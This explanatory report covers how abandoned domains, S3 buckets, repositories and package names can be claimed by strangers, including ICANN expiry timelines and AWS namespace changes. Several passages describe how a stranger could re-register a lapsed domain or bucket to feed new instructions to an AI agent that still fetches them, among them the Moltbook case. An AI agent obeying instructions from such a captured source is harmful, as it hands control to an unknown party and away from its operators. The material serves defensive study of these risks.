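# When abandoned names can be claimed again: reuse rules for domains, storage buckets, repositories, packages and AI models

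## How an abandoned name can pass to a stranger

Software finds other software by name. A browser looks up a domain, a build tool downloads a package, and an AI agent loads a file of instructions from an address in its configuration. The companies and non-profit organisations that issue these names each have rules for what happens when a holder dies, goes bankrupt, closes an account or leaves a bill unpaid. Some of those rules let a stranger claim the same name. Software that still uses the name will then connect to whatever the stranger has put there, often with no sign that anything has changed.

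An identifier, or name, is a string that software uses to find a resource, such as a domain (example.com), a storage bucket, an owner and repository on a code-hosting site, a package or an AI model. A reference is a place in code, configuration or an agent's memory that still uses the identifier. The holder can give up an identifier in a minute, but the references to it are on other people's machines, and usually nobody has a list of them.

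The standard for web addresses, *Uniform Resource Identifier (URI)* (Berners-Lee, Fielding and Masinter, 2005), does not require an address to keep identifying the same resource, though it calls that a common goal. It describes references as "late-binding", meaning that what comes back depends on when the address is accessed, regardless of what the person who wrote the reference intended. Only whoever controls the namespace and the resource can guarantee that the address will keep identifying the same thing. A related standard that aims at permanence, *Uniform Resource Names (URNs)* (Saint-Andre and Klensin, 2017), describes names that lead a reader to the right document even after a domain has changed hands. These names work only while somebody maintains the table that maps each one to its current location, and that sort of maintenance stops when a holder disappears.

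Suppose a small firm sets up an agent that fetches its instructions each day from a page on the firm's own domain. The firm closes and nobody renews the domain, but the agent keeps running on a machine that nobody switches off. Eventually the fetch fails, and the agent continues with the last instructions it received. Then a stranger registers the domain and puts a new file at the old address. The next day the agent sends the same request as before and the fetch succeeds, but the agent can't tell from the address that the file has a different author.

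Real agents have worked in much the same way. In January 2026 the setup file for Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, contained an instruction for each agent to fetch a page from moltbook.com at intervals of four hours or more and follow it. Willison (2026), in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*, wrote that everyone had better hope the site's owner stayed honest and nobody broke in. If the domain had lapsed, a stranger could have registered it and given the agents new instructions, just as an intruder could have.

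The firm's agent is an abandoned agent, meaning an AI agent that keeps running and acting after the person or organisation responsible for it has stopped supervising it. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026), a speculative design paper about agents on blockchains, describes this happening when an owner dies, loses the keys or belongs to an organisation that dissolves, after which nobody monitors or corrects the agent. *Zombie Agent*, an entry in NHIMG's industry glossary, covers nearly the same case and adds that the agent still has valid credentials.

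Whoever re-registers an abandoned domain also gains the trust left over from its earlier use. Lever, Walls and colleagues, in *Domain-Z*, call this "residual trust" and found that attackers re-register domains to exploit it. Some of a domain's clients are people with browsers, who might notice an unfamiliar page, but *Domains Do Change Their Spots* points out that others are automated processes such as system updates. Email has the same weakness, and Mills and Kucherawy (2014) proposed a remedy in *The Require-Recipient-Valid-Since Header Field and SMTP Service Extension*. The sender states a date on which it knew who owned the mailbox, and the receiving server can hold back the message if the mailbox has changed hands since. An ordinary web address in a configuration file includes no date that would allow the same check.

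A name can pass to a stranger without references to it ever failing. When a user of the code-hosting site GitHub renames an account, GitHub redirects the old repository addresses to the new ones until somebody else registers the old account name and creates a repository with the old repository name. *Supply Chain Insecurity* (2026), a study of how iOS apps obtain their components, points out that someone may notice an expired domain because it stops working before a stranger revives it, whereas a redirect keeps everything running until the stranger takes over.

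### The capture window

Release is the moment at which someone other than the former holder can claim an identifier. Capture is a stranger's claiming of a released identifier that running software still trusts. The capture window is the time between release and the end of the last running reference. If a registry releases a name on day r and the last reference stops on day e, then

capture window = max(0, e − r)

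where the zero covers the harmless case in which every reference has stopped before release.

In the example, let day 0 be the day the firm's domain expires. The domain becomes available to strangers on day 54, and somebody finally switches the agent off on day 200. The window is 200 − 54 = 146 days. The agent fetches once a day, so a stranger who registered the domain at once would have about 146 chances to instruct it; on a four-hour schedule it would be about 876. If the registry held the name back for a further 90 days, r would move to 144 and the window would shrink to 56 days. If the registry retired the name permanently, r would never arrive and there would be no window. (Fifty-four days is a realistic figure. The usual phases of a domain's expiry, in the outline given in PyPI's *Preventing Domain Resurrection Attacks*, a post by the public repository of Python packages, add up to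 between 35 and 80 days.)

A registry controls r but has almost no influence on e. In the example, an extra hold of 146 days would have closed the window, but the registry could have known that number only in hindsight. When an agent is abandoned, there may be no one left to stop the last reference, and then any fixed hold only postpones the window.

The formula gives the time available for a capture, which may come late or never. Desirable names are often taken quickly. *Game of Registrars* found that buyers re-registered 10% of deleted .com domains on the day of deletion. Some registrars also sell their customers' expired names before the public can register them, which makes r earlier. An attacker may face no competition for a name, because some domains that matter for security hold little interest for the traders who bid on expired names, as *Domains Do Change Their Spots* argues.

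References to abandoned resources last because the people who could remove them don't learn that the resources are gone. *Can I Take Your Subdomain?* (2020) gives two possible reasons why a domain's records still point to resources that no longer exist: the person who gave up the resource did not tell the domain's owner, or the resource expired and nobody noticed. These leftover references can bring heavy traffic. About 150 abandoned storage buckets on Amazon's cloud still drew more than 8 million requests in two months, according to The Record's *Researchers warn of risks tied to abandoned cloud storage buckets*.

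*Zombies in Alternate Realities* (Thottungal Valapu, Jonker, Sommese and Heidemann, 2026) comes closest to measuring the model. It divides a domain's history into "ownership epochs", each a period of continuous control by one party, and counts the links in other systems that outlive the epoch in which they were created. Maven Central, a repository of Java software, checks once that a publisher controls a domain and then permanently grants a matching namespace. Of its 31,853 namespaces, 4,842 (15%) had outlived their epoch. The share was 24% for domain names that users had written into the Ethereum Name Service, a directory of cryptocurrency wallets on a blockchain. Among newly registered domains, it was about 2.7% for the certificates that let a browser authenticate a website.

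Certificates do better because they expire. A stale certificate lasted a median of 75 days after its domain had gone, while stale entries in the other two systems have no expiry date. Adding an expiry date to the reference therefore caps e without changing r. The same wallet directory has a newer method that checks the domain on every use and leaves no stale links.

These percentages count links that are open to abuse, whether or not anyone has abused them. They may be too low, because the researchers could not detect when a domain changed owners without being registered again. In Maven Central, the researchers found 214 namespaces where someone published software after the domain had been registered again. Some of these publishers may be the original ones, since Maven Central does not withdraw the old publishing rights.

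### Lapse by non-payment and release by deletion

A domain registration lapses when nobody pays to renew it. The registrar offers the holder some weeks to renew, and then the name goes back on sale without anyone having decided to give it up. Thottungal Valapu and colleagues found that most of the stale links in Maven Central and the wallet directory began this way, and that losses clustered just after anniversaries of registration, when renewals fall due. They also note that grace periods, during which a former holder can still recover a name, help only owners who intend to keep it. An owner who has died, for example, cannot respond to renewal notices. Cloud resources can be lost the same way, because a provider will eventually close an unpaid account and delete its contents.

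A basic account on GitHub, the Python Package Index (PyPI) or Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, is free and doesn't lapse through inactivity, so the name stays with its holder until somebody deletes or renames the account. A newcomer who wants a dormant GitHub username has little recourse, since GitHub considers releasing a claimed name only after a valid trademark complaint. However, GitHub forbids holding names inactively for future use and may remove or rename such accounts without notice, so an inactive holder is safe in practice but has no guarantee of keeping the name.

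An operator who shuts down carefully and deletes every account may give strangers a chance to claim names that would have stayed unavailable if the accounts had been left alone. If the operator simply disappears, the GitHub account remains and nobody else can claim its names, although the domain begins to lapse.

A stranger can take over an inactive holder's name, even if it was never released, when control of it depends on another name that has lapsed. PyPI accounts, for example, depend on email addresses, some of them at private domains. A stranger who buys such a domain after it expires can receive mail there, request a password reset and, if the account has no second login factor, take over the account and its packages. The relevant r is therefore the domain's. PyPI reports that this happened to at least one project in 2022. It now watches for expiring domains, and since June 2025 it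 has stopped treating more than 1,800 email addresses as verified.

### Five kinds of rule

Under the quickest rule, immediate release, anyone may take a name as soon as its holder deletes the resource. Amazon Web Services (AWS) applies this rule to storage buckets in its shared namespace, and its *Namespaces for general purpose buckets* warns that the next holder may receive requests meant for the deleted bucket. If the firm's instructions had been in such a bucket, and the bucket had been deleted on day 0, the window would have been the full 200 days. Immediate release wastes no names and lets honest newcomers take them without waiting. It also exposes names to squatting, because each name goes to whoever requests it first, and automated programs can request it fastest. There is a similar race for domains when they finally become free. *Game of Registrars* found that in .org, more than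 half of the re-registrations on the day of deletion took place within a span of 30 seconds.

A cooling-off period is a time after deletion when strangers cannot claim the name, whether or not the former holder can recover it. GitHub makes the name of a deleted account available again after 90 days, according to *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025), though anyone can claim the old name of a renamed account. The delay gives people time to notice and repair broken references, but only if someone is watching for them. It holds back honest newcomers for as long as squatters, who can note the release date and wait. It causes little scarcity because every name becomes available again.

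Under permanent retirement, which GitHub also calls tombstoning, nobody can ever claim the name again. The supply of available names therefore keeps shrinking, and short, obvious words are the hardest to replace. A volunteer who revives a dead project must choose a new name and persuade every user to switch. A squatter could even make names unavailable on purpose by registering and deleting them. These drawbacks favour a limited version, and GitHub retires only names whose use has passed a threshold, which leaves some abandoned names open to strangers. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) found 121 agent skills (packages of instructions and scripts that extend an AI agent) pointing to seven abandoned GitHub repositories that a stranger could have re-created. Among the skills with download figures, the median was 25 downloads, but one had 2,032.

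An account-scoped name contains its holder's account number, so no other account can create it. AWS offers such names for buckets as an alternative to the shared namespace. Two customers can each have a bucket whose name begins with "logs", so squatting has no point. However, the names are long, and in one example from AWS the compulsory suffix leaves only 37 of the 63 permitted characters. They are also hard to transfer, because a successor firm must either take over the old account or rewrite every reference. The protection depends on the account number. Maven Central, by contrast, ties the namespace com.example to the domain example.com, and if the domain changes hands, the right to publish goes with it.

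In a name transfer, the people who run the registry decide to reassign a name to a new holder. Unlike a timer, a reviewer can tell a project's successor from a squatter, and a transfer can bring a scarce name back into legitimate use. But review takes staff time, reviewers can be fooled, and who benefits depends on the evidence they ask for. GitHub asks for a company name and a trademark registration number, among other things, so a volunteer who has maintained an orphaned project for years may have no claim to its name. Existing references to the name also then lead to the new holder, so software written for the former holder depends on the reviewer's judgement of the new one.

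People who write references can protect themselves under any of these rules by pinning, which means referring to an exact version by a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from the content. A new holder of the name then cannot substitute other content. If the firm had pinned its instructions, the agent would have rejected the stranger's file. Holzbauer and colleagues similarly recommend snapshots that nobody can alter for skill marketplaces. However, a hash detects changed content but not a change of holder. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026), which followed a public directory of tools for AI agents over 89 days, recorded 12 entries that vanished and came back with different content, and the hashes could not show whether any of those names had changed hands. Pinning also suits a software package better than it suits the firm's agent, which fetched its instructions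 every day because the firm meant to change them.

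## Expired domain names under ICANN's rules

In the example of the firm and its agent, strangers could not register the domain until 54 days after it expired. That wait follows from the rules of the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), the non-profit organisation that coordinates the domain name system. ICANN makes rules for generic domains, such as those ending in .com or .org, and enforces them through contracts with registries and registrars. A registry keeps the central database for an ending, and registrars sell registrations to the public, sometimes through resellers.

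ICANN's Expired Registration Recovery Policy covers most of what happens after a missed renewal. It sets out what a registrar must do for the "registrant at expiration", meaning whoever had the right to renew the name immediately before it expired. An older rule, the Expired Domain Deletion Policy, limits how long a registrar can keep an unrenewed name before deleting it.

### From expiry to release

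The periods in these policies start when a domain's registration expires, not when its operator dies or closes down. Expiry may come much later, because a registration can last up to ten years and many registrars will keep renewing it as long as they can charge a stored card.

The registrar must send the holder at least two reminders before a name expires, one about a month ahead (26 to 35 days) and one about a week ahead (4 to 10 days). Within five days after expiry, it must send another with renewal instructions, unless the holder has already renewed the name or the registrar has deleted it. The reminders must reach the holder without requiring any action, such as logging in, so email is acceptable.

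According to Konings (2008), *Issues Report on Post-Expiration Domain Name Recovery*, the registry automatically renews a registration for a year on the day after it expires, often billing the registrar at once. The registrar has 45 days to delete the name and get the fee back. ICANN calls this the auto-renew grace period, but it mainly benefits the registrar. How long the holder can still renew depends on the registrar's terms, and ICANN's *5 Things every Domain Name Registrant should know* describes an optional period of 1 to 45 days.

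After the automatic renewal, the public record shows an expiry date a year in the future, even though the holder has paid nothing (Konings, 2011, *Final Report on the Post-Expiration Domain Name Recovery Policy Development Process*). Anyone who checked only this date, by hand or with a program, would conclude that the domain was safe.

Before deleting the name, the registrar must interrupt its DNS, the system that translates a domain into the address of a machine, so the website and email stop working. The interruption must cover at least the last eight days in which the holder can renew. If the registrar deletes the name less than eight days after expiry, the interruption runs from expiry to deletion. The registrar may show a web page there during this time, but the page must state prominently that the registration has expired and explain how to renew it.

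Registrars may delete a registration at any time after it expires, so a holder who counts on having 45 days may have only one or two. After deletion, the registry must hold the name for 30 days, the Redemption Grace Period, during which the former holder can ask the registrar to restore it, usually for a fee. During this period, the registry switches off the name's DNS, blocks transfers and marks the name as being in redemption in public registration data. About five days of "pending deletion" follow, when nobody can recover or register the name. After that, anyone can register it.

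ICANN illustrates the interruption rule with a name that expires on 1 October and that the registrar deletes on 20 October. Adding the redemption period and the pending deletion gives the date of release:

| Date | Day | What happens | Can the former holder recover the name? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 October | 0 | The registration expires | Yes, by renewing |
| 12 October | 11 | Latest start of the DNS interruption | Yes, by renewing |
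| 20 October | 19 | The registrar deletes the name and redemption begins | Yes, by redeeming it |
| 19 November | 49 | Redemption ends and pending deletion begins | No |
| 24 November | 54 | Release | Only by registering it before anyone else does |

If d is the number of days between expiry and deletion, release comes on day

r = d + 30 + 5, where d lies between 0 and 45

which gives the usual range of 35 to 80 days. Somebody switched the firm's agent off on day 200, so its capture window could have been as long as 165 days or as short as 120. The difference depends entirely on when the registrar chose to delete the name.

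ICANN's summary for registrars, *Expired Registration Recovery Policy (ERRP) and Expired Domain Deletion Policy (EDDP)*, lists exceptions to the 45-day limit. A registrar may keep an unrenewed name registered for longer for reasons such as a court order, a payment dispute or the holder's bankruptcy proceedings. A firm in bankruptcy may therefore keep its domain past the limit, but one that just stops trading has no such protection. Another exception covers a domain whose nameserver provides DNS to third parties. This is the only listed exception that concerns other people's dependence on a name, and it would not cover a domain from which an agent merely fetches a file.

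### Auctions before deletion

The redemption period begins only when a registrar deletes a name, and a registrar that can sell the name has good reason not to delete it. Many registrars instead auction the name during the 45 days after expiry and reassign it to the highest bidder, according to *ICANN Contractual Compliance Enforcement of the ERRP & EDDP* (Hedlund, 2022). The name stays at the same registrar, so it never enters redemption or becomes available for ordinary registration. Hedlund, who ran ICANN's enforcement department, confirms that the policies do not prohibit this.

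The permission usually comes from the holder's own contract. Konings found in 2008 that many registration agreements allowed the registrar to renew a name for itself if the holder did not, and then transfer it to an affiliate or another buyer. Konings also cites Rob Hall, a registrar representative, who said at a 2007 ICANN meeting that names worth more than $6 no longer reached the redemption period, and that registrars had in effect become the registries for those names.

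GoDaddy, one of the largest registrars, publishes a *Standard domain expiration timeline*. The company parks a domain five days after expiry, which stops the website and email. The holder can renew at the normal price until day 18, when an additional fee begins. On day 26 GoDaddy lists the name for auction, and from day 30 an active bid prevents the holder from renewing. If nobody bids, a closeout sale runs from day 36 to day 41, and a pending purchase there also prevents recovery. The holder of an unsold name can still recover it until day 72.

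These last dates fit a deletion on about day 42, followed by 30 days of redemption. Five days of pending deletion would then put release at about day 77, although GoDaddy says it cannot predict the date. A holder may lose a name on day 30 if somebody else wants it, but otherwise has six more weeks to recover it. GoDaddy calls its extra charge from day 18 a "redemption fee", although ICANN's redemption period cannot begin while the registrar is still auctioning the name. Hedlund reports that such loose use of terms leads holders to miss their chance to renew.

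The recovery policy gives the former holder some protection in an auction. If a registrar changes the registration data after expiry under a term of the registration agreement, paragraph 1.2 still defines the registrant at expiration as whoever the record named immediately before the change. The registrar therefore cannot end that person's right to renew by entering its own name or a buyer's. The required notices must also go to the former holder. Paragraph 2.2.5 requires the registrar to let the former holder renew from expiry until the end of the DNS interruption.

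Paragraph 2.2.5 lets the holder renew until the DNS interruption ends, but the policy requires an interruption only for registrations that the registrar has "deleted". Hedlund points out that this word could have two meanings. If it includes removing a name from the holder's account to give it to a buyer, the registrar must also interrupt the DNS of an auctioned name, and its holder has the same right to renew. If it means only that the registrar has sent a delete command to the registry, an auctioned name needs no interruption, and the policy sets no minimum time for renewal.

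The second meaning would also remove the warning that an outage gives the domain's users. A name that a registrar deletes is out of service for at least 30 days before a stranger can take it over, and for at least 38 days if the registrar waited eight days or more to delete it. An auctioned name could keep working until the buyer points it at a different machine, so references to it would never fail, as with the GitHub redirects described earlier. GoDaddy exceeds this minimum by parking every domain on its standard timetable three weeks before the auction.

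An auction also lets an attacker act sooner. At GoDaddy, someone who knows that an agent still fetches instructions from the firm's domain could bid for it on day 26, about 51 days before it would probably be released if unsold.

### How the rules came about

ICANN developed the redemption period in 2002, after growing complaints about names that registrars had deleted against their holders' wishes. Registries and registrars could choose whether to offer it. Sales of expired names were already a concern by January 2002, when ICANN questioned whether an "auction" promoted by the trading site Afternic.com was compatible with the registrars' contracts.

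ICANN published its *Expired Domain Deletion Policy* (2004) on 21 September 2004, and it took effect that December. Registrars then had to delete a name by the end of the 45 days unless the holder had consented to its renewal, according to ICANN's announcement (2004). ICANN's *Advisory* (2004), issued the same day as the policy, reported that two registrars, Tucows and Network Solutions, had announced plans within the previous two weeks to sell or auction expired registrations directly, a practice that would let registrars avoid deleting them.

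In 2008 the At-Large Advisory Committee, which represents individual internet users within ICANN, asked for stronger rules. According to Konings's report of that year, the committee wanted holders to have a guaranteed 30 to 45 days after expiry to recover a name, with no sale or auction during that time. ICANN set up a working group, which began discussions in July 2009 and settled on a minimum of eight days. Some members had asked for research into how often people lost names unintentionally, but nobody presented any figures. The group also agreed to make the redemption period compulsory for most generic endings.

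The working group's eight-day interruption applied to every expired name. Its recommendation, which Konings reproduces in the 2011 report, called for the interruption "at some point following expiration" and required that the holder be able to renew until it ended. Registrars could delete names early, but the recommendation did not make the interruption depend on deletion. But in the policy that took effect on 31 August 2013, both paragraphs on the interruption begin "For registrations deleted". The uncertainty about auctions therefore seems to come from how ICANN turned the recommendation into a rule.

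ICANN revised the policy in February 2024 to fit its new rules on registration data and gave registrars until 21 August 2025 to comply. The revised text still ties the interruption to deletion and does not mention auctions.

### Whom the outage warns

The working group chose to interrupt service because it thought this might be one of the more effective ways to get a holder's attention. This assumes that the holder, or somebody who can reach the holder, still uses the domain and will ask why it has failed. The reminders depend on somebody reading them. The At-Large Advisory Committee's 2008 request lists several reasons why nobody might: a spam filter catches the message, the mailbox still exists but nobody checks it, the contact details are out of date, or a privacy service does not forward the mail. Some holders are not on record, because a reseller registered the domain under another name.

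If the firm's contact address is at its own domain, the two reminders sent before expiry should arrive, but any sent during the interruption will not. GoDaddy sends notices for up to 30 days after expiry, but email at the domain stops on day 5. The working group knew of this problem but considered it impractical to impose a solution, so it recommended that registrars use another contact address if they have one and advise customers to provide one. The policy includes this advice only as a suggested best practice.

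Resellers add another point of failure. Hedlund found that some registrars thought notifying a reseller was enough, even if the reseller never told the holder. In other cases, the holder paid the reseller for a renewal but the reseller did not pay the registrar. ICANN audited 58 registrars in 2017 and 2018 and found shortcomings under the recovery policy at 21. Between September 2020 and August 2022, it also required 19 plans to correct failures in renewal duties, mostly involving the compulsory reminders.

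An agent that uses the domain receives none of these notices. The working group defined the interruption as a complete loss of service, except for an informational web page on port 80, the port for unencrypted web traffic. Under that definition, an agent that fetched its instructions over an encrypted connection would get an error, while one using an unencrypted connection could receive a page about renewing the domain instead. If the firm no longer exists, neither result alerts anyone who can act.

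Software could respond more usefully to an expired domain, because the registry must mark a name in redemption in its public data, which lets a program tell expiry from a temporary fault. The Python Package Index already checks domain status to protect its users' accounts. But an auctioned name never enters redemption, so it never receives that mark. Software would have to detect the change of holder or the parked page instead. A stopped website looks much the same whether its owner has died or a server has broken down.

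### Domains outside these rules

ICANN's expiry policies do not apply to country-code domains, such as those ending in .uk (United Kingdom) or .de (Germany). Each country's registry has its own rules, and ICANN's enforcement staff close complaints about these names as out of scope. GoDaddy excludes more than 50 endings from its standard timetable, most of them country codes. These include .uk, .de and .jp, as well as .co (Colombia) and .tv (Tuvalu), which are used by many businesses with no connection to those countries.

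The differences can affect the order of events as well as the number of days. Enom, another registrar, warns that some country-code domains enter redemption before their expiry date and have no grace period afterwards. For those domains, the calculation of 35 to 80 days would start from the wrong day. Estimating the capture window for an agent that depends on a country-code domain therefore requires the rules of that domain's registry.

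The rules also differ for a few generic domain endings. The recovery policy exempts "sponsored" registries, which serve a narrower community, from the duty to offer a redemption period. Registrars must interrupt the DNS of expired names only where the registry permits it, because the working group noted that they might be unable to do so for names under .tel.

### Proposals since 2025

In May 2025 ICANN asked for comments on a review of both expiry policies. ICANN's *Public Comment Summary Report* (2025) records ten submissions, which disagree on whether the rules need to change. The At-Large Advisory Committee wanted to merge the two policies, define terms such as "delete" and extend registrars' duties to their resellers. The groups representing business users and intellectual property owners were more concerned about registrars that keep or sell valuable names. ICANN Business Constituency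 (2025) argued that many domains never reach expiry or deletion. The World Intellectual Property Organization's arbitration centre made a similar observation and cited court cases in which registrars might be liable for taking control of names early.

Tucows and the groups that represent registrars and registries saw no need for new rules. The two groups argued that ICANN receives few complaints about expiry. According to Hedlund's figures, about 6% of 36,409 complaints in the two years to August 2022, or roughly 2,200, indicated a problem with renewal. However, complaints are a poor measure of the harm from auctions. ICANN does not prohibit auctions, so a former holder gains little by complaining about one. An operator who has died or dissolved cannot complain at all, and people whose software now connects to a stranger's server may never find out.

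Supporters of reform don't have good figures either. In 2011 the working group had no count of accidental losses. In 2025 an individual commenter, Alejandro Suca Concha, was still suggesting that ICANN publish how many expired names their holders recovered and how many went to auction without a fair chance of recovery. Those numbers would show how often the redemption period protects holders.

The Non-Commercial Stakeholder Group, which represents non-commercial users, made the proposal that would shorten the capture window most. It asked for a 90-day hold before anyone could re-register certain "high-priority" domains, such as .org names and those of humanitarian organisations or independent journalists. The hold would take 90 days off the window for the firm in the earlier example, but the firm would probably not qualify because the proposal concerns names that matter to the public. The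 hold would also not affect auctions unless the rule covered transfers to a buyer as well.

The council of the Generic Names Supporting Organization (GNSO), the part of ICANN that makes policy for generic domains, decides on any further work. ICANN staff presented an updated review to the council in October 2025. After the council's November meeting, its chair, Payne, in *Expiration Policies*, asked members to find out whether their groups wanted more work on the subject. In February, the GNSO Council (2026) listed the expiry policies in a planning document as a possible next project, without deciding how urgent or important they were. It left open a new policy process, smaller changes outside that process, and no action. In June, members were still discussing a test run of the method for ranking future projects, according to the council's minutes (GNSO Council, 2026).

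## Deleted Amazon S3 bucket names

Amazon's Simple Storage Service (S3) stores files in buckets, and a bucket's name is part of the web address of every file in it. Customers have shared one pool of names since the service opened in 2006. Deleting a bucket returns its name to the pool, where another account can claim it, according to AWS's *Migrate to Amazon S3 account regional namespaces*. When a registrar deletes a domain, the former holder normally has 30 days to recover it, but Amazon offers no such period for a deleted bucket.

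A bucket name has to be unique only within a partition, which is AWS's term for a group of its regions. The four partitions are the standard regions, China, the US government cloud and the European sovereign cloud. Someone in Ohio could therefore claim the name of a bucket deleted in Ireland, while a bucket in China could have had the same name even before the deletion.

A deleted bucket's name can't be reused until the deletion has spread through all the regions. This often happens within a few hours but can take 48 to 72 hours, according to AWS's *Why do I get the error "A conflicting conditional operation..."*. Once the name is free, its former holder has no priority over anyone else. AWS advises customers who must keep a name to empty the bucket instead of deleting it.

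Some names don't become available on this schedule. In *Can not create s3 bucket*, a thread on AWS's support forum, a customer could not reuse a name several months after deleting the bucket, even though S3 returned an error meaning that the bucket did not exist. The replies gave conflicting explanations. One claimed that nobody can ever reuse a bucket name, which contradicts AWS's own guidance.

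After a bucket is deleted, requests to it return a "NoSuchBucket" error until someone creates a new bucket with the same name. The error message includes the bucket's name, so anyone who finds a dead link learns which name to register. Once a stranger has created the bucket and put a public file at the old path, the same request succeeds. Clients get no certificate warning, because the address is on Amazon's domain and Amazon's certificate is valid whoever holds the bucket. If a company's website draws its pages from the deleted bucket, the stranger's pages appear under the company's domain.

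Clients also write to buckets, so a program that uploads logs or backups may start sending them to the new holder of the bucket name. Unit 42, a security research group, studied a related risk, redirected data streams, in 2026.

### How long references to deleted buckets last

In November 2024 the security company watchTowr began searching the internet for references to S3 buckets that no longer existed. It looked mainly in software, documentation and deployment instructions, and only considered organisations with many users, such as governments, Fortune 500 companies and major open-source projects. The researchers registered the promising names they found through AWS's ordinary form and logged the requests each bucket received.

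In the experiment mentioned earlier, about 150 buckets received more than 8 million requests in two months. According to watchTowr's *8 Million Requests Later*, the experiment cost a little over $400, or about $3 a bucket, including logging. Requests came from government networks in the United States (including NASA), the United Kingdom, Poland, Australia, South Korea, Turkey, Taiwan and Chile. Others came from military networks, banks, universities, a major payment card network and security companies.

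The total is a poor guide to how many requests a typical deleted bucket receives, because watchTowr chose names that were likely to be popular. It also counts requests rather than machines, and one machine can send thousands. More than a million requests were for a single type of file, which lists the components that a build tool should download for a Java program. About 2,000 were for a JavaScript file that watchTowr singled out.

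Some of these clients had safeguards against a malicious reply. Linux servers looking for updates to an antivirus product used tools that check a cryptographic signature, so they would have rejected a stranger's package. Many Mac applications used an updater called Sparkle, which checks that a new version comes from the same developer as the old one. However, Sparkle does not by default require a signature on the file that announces the update, so an attacker could have used the release notes to persuade people to download a malicious copy by hand.

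Other clients appeared to have no protection. Newly started network appliances, which control remote access to a company's systems, requested their configuration from one of the buckets. Whoever supplied that file would have controlled the appliance. An agent that fetches its instructions from a bucket faces much the same risk unless it checks who wrote them.

Two of the buckets show how late e, the end of the last running reference, can be. Emscripten, an open-source programming tool, removed the mozilla-games bucket from its documentation in March 2015, but clients were still requesting its installer more than nine years later. watchTowr could not tell when the earlier holder had deleted the bucket, so the capture window may have been shorter than nine years. The other belonged to Houseparty, a social network that shut down in 2021. Requests for its Mac application and updates still came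 from almost 3,000 internet addresses. Some of these requests were automatic checks by installed copies of the program, which closely resemble an abandoned agent.

Attackers have used the same method. In 2023 the security company Checkmarx discovered that someone had taken over a recently abandoned bucket and used it to poison bignum, a JavaScript package, according to TechTarget's *WatchTowr warns abandoned S3 buckets pose supply chain risk*.

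AWS told TechTarget that its services were operating as expected and that the problem arose because customers deleted buckets that other people's applications still used. It still blocked the names that watchTowr handed over, so nobody can create those buckets again. AWS can evidently retire a name permanently, but in this case it did so only after outsiders had found and registered the names.

Benjamin Harris, watchTowr's chief executive, wants AWS to ban the reuse of every bucket name that a customer has ever used. He acknowledges that a ban might make S3 less convenient, such as for customers who move a bucket from one account to another. He told The Record that he would defer to AWS on why it had not adopted the idea. A narrower rule could avoid some of the inconvenience by letting only the last account to hold a name create it again. AWS could also retire only names that still receive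 requests. It could identify them without searching the internet because S3 answers every request for a missing bucket, but it would have trouble telling an abandoned program from a web crawler.

Returning a name to its former holder is harder than blocking it. watchTowr returned a few buckets to companies where it already had contacts. To return the others, it would have had to work out who in an organisation of perhaps 20,000 people was entitled to the bucket, and a mistake could have given the name to the wrong person.

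### Names that only one account can create

On 12 March 2026 AWS began offering a second kind of bucket name, in what it calls an account regional namespace. AWS's *Amazon S3 introduces account regional namespaces for general purpose buckets* (2026) gives its initial coverage as 37 regions, at no additional cost. The customer chooses the first part of the name, and the rest follows a fixed pattern:

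`prefix-accountnumber-region-an`

For example, account 111122223333 could create `agent-files-111122223333-us-west-2-an` in the us-west-2 region. AWS rejects any other account's request for a name with that suffix, even after the original account deletes the bucket.

The suffix counts towards the limit of 63 characters. An account number has 12 digits, and the hyphens and the final "an" take up another five characters, which leaves

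characters for the prefix = 63 − 17 − length of the region code

The code us-east-1 has nine characters, so 37 remain. With a longer code such as ap-southeast-1, only 32 remain.

Including an account number in an ordinary global bucket name does not protect the name after deletion, because AWS does not refuse it to other accounts. Parad's *Actually Fixing AWS S3* describes how this affected AWS's own Cloud Development Kit, a tool for setting up cloud resources. The kit stored its templates in a bucket whose name combined a fixed string with the customer's account number and region. Account numbers are not secret, so if a customer deleted the bucket, an attacker could work out the name and claim it. The kit might then fetch the attacker's template and deploy it with broad permissions. Aqua Security found more than 38,000 susceptible accounts, and AWS changed the kit in July 2024.

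To create a bucket in the new namespace, a program must send the full name and set the `x-amz-bucket-namespace` header to `account-regional`. An organisation can make this compulsory by using the condition `s3:x-amz-bucket-namespace` in a policy that denies any request to create a bucket without that setting. Administrators can apply the policy to particular users or to every account in the organisation. AWS suggests starting with test accounts and extending the policy to production only after migration, because it would otherwise block the work of teams that still depend on global names.

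The new namespace is optional, and buckets still get a global name by default. Existing buckets cannot be renamed, according to AWS's *Introducing account regional namespaces for Amazon S3 general purpose buckets*, and deleting one still makes its name available for reuse. The new namespace is not available in AWS's regions in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates.

The day after the launch, One Cloud Please's *Bucketsquatting is (Finally) Dead* (2026) welcomed the change but conceded that the problem was "dying, not dead", since existing buckets and published templates gained no protection. Parad is more critical, objecting that every tool and library that creates buckets has to adopt the new names separately. These limits matter for abandoned agents because an agent set up before March 2026 will have an older kind of bucket name, and once its operator has gone, there may be nobody to move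 it to a new one.

To migrate, an operator who is still around has to create a new bucket, copy the files and change every reference. AWS recommends watching the old bucket until requests fall to zero, then keeping it for a further period, with 14 days as a reasonable default. This gives the holder a rare chance to check whether a name is still in use before giving it up. But two weeks without requests do not rule out a program that connects once a month, or a machine that somebody has switched off for the summer.

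AWS therefore says the safest course is to keep the old bucket indefinitely, even if it is empty. The holder in effect retires the name, but only for as long as they keep the account open.

### Checking the owner from the client's side

The bucket owner condition protects clients that use either kind of name. AWS introduced it in September 2020, according to *Amazon S3 bucket owner condition helps to validate correct bucket ownership* (2020). The client includes in its request the number of the account it expects to own the bucket. S3 first compares this with the actual owner's number, and if they differ, the request fails with an "Access Denied" error.

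Suppose the firm's agent had fetched its instructions from a bucket and included the firm's account number in each request. A stranger could still have claimed the bucket's name, but the agent would have received an error instead of the stranger's file. The check also covers uploads, so the stranger would not have received the agent's logs either. When a client copies a file between buckets, it can check the owner of both.

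For this agent the condition is more practical than pinning, because the same account can change the file as often as needed. The condition does not protect against an intruder who gets into the firm's account. According to AWS's *Verifying bucket ownership with bucket owner condition*, the check also covers only ownership and does not guarantee that the bucket's settings match any earlier state.

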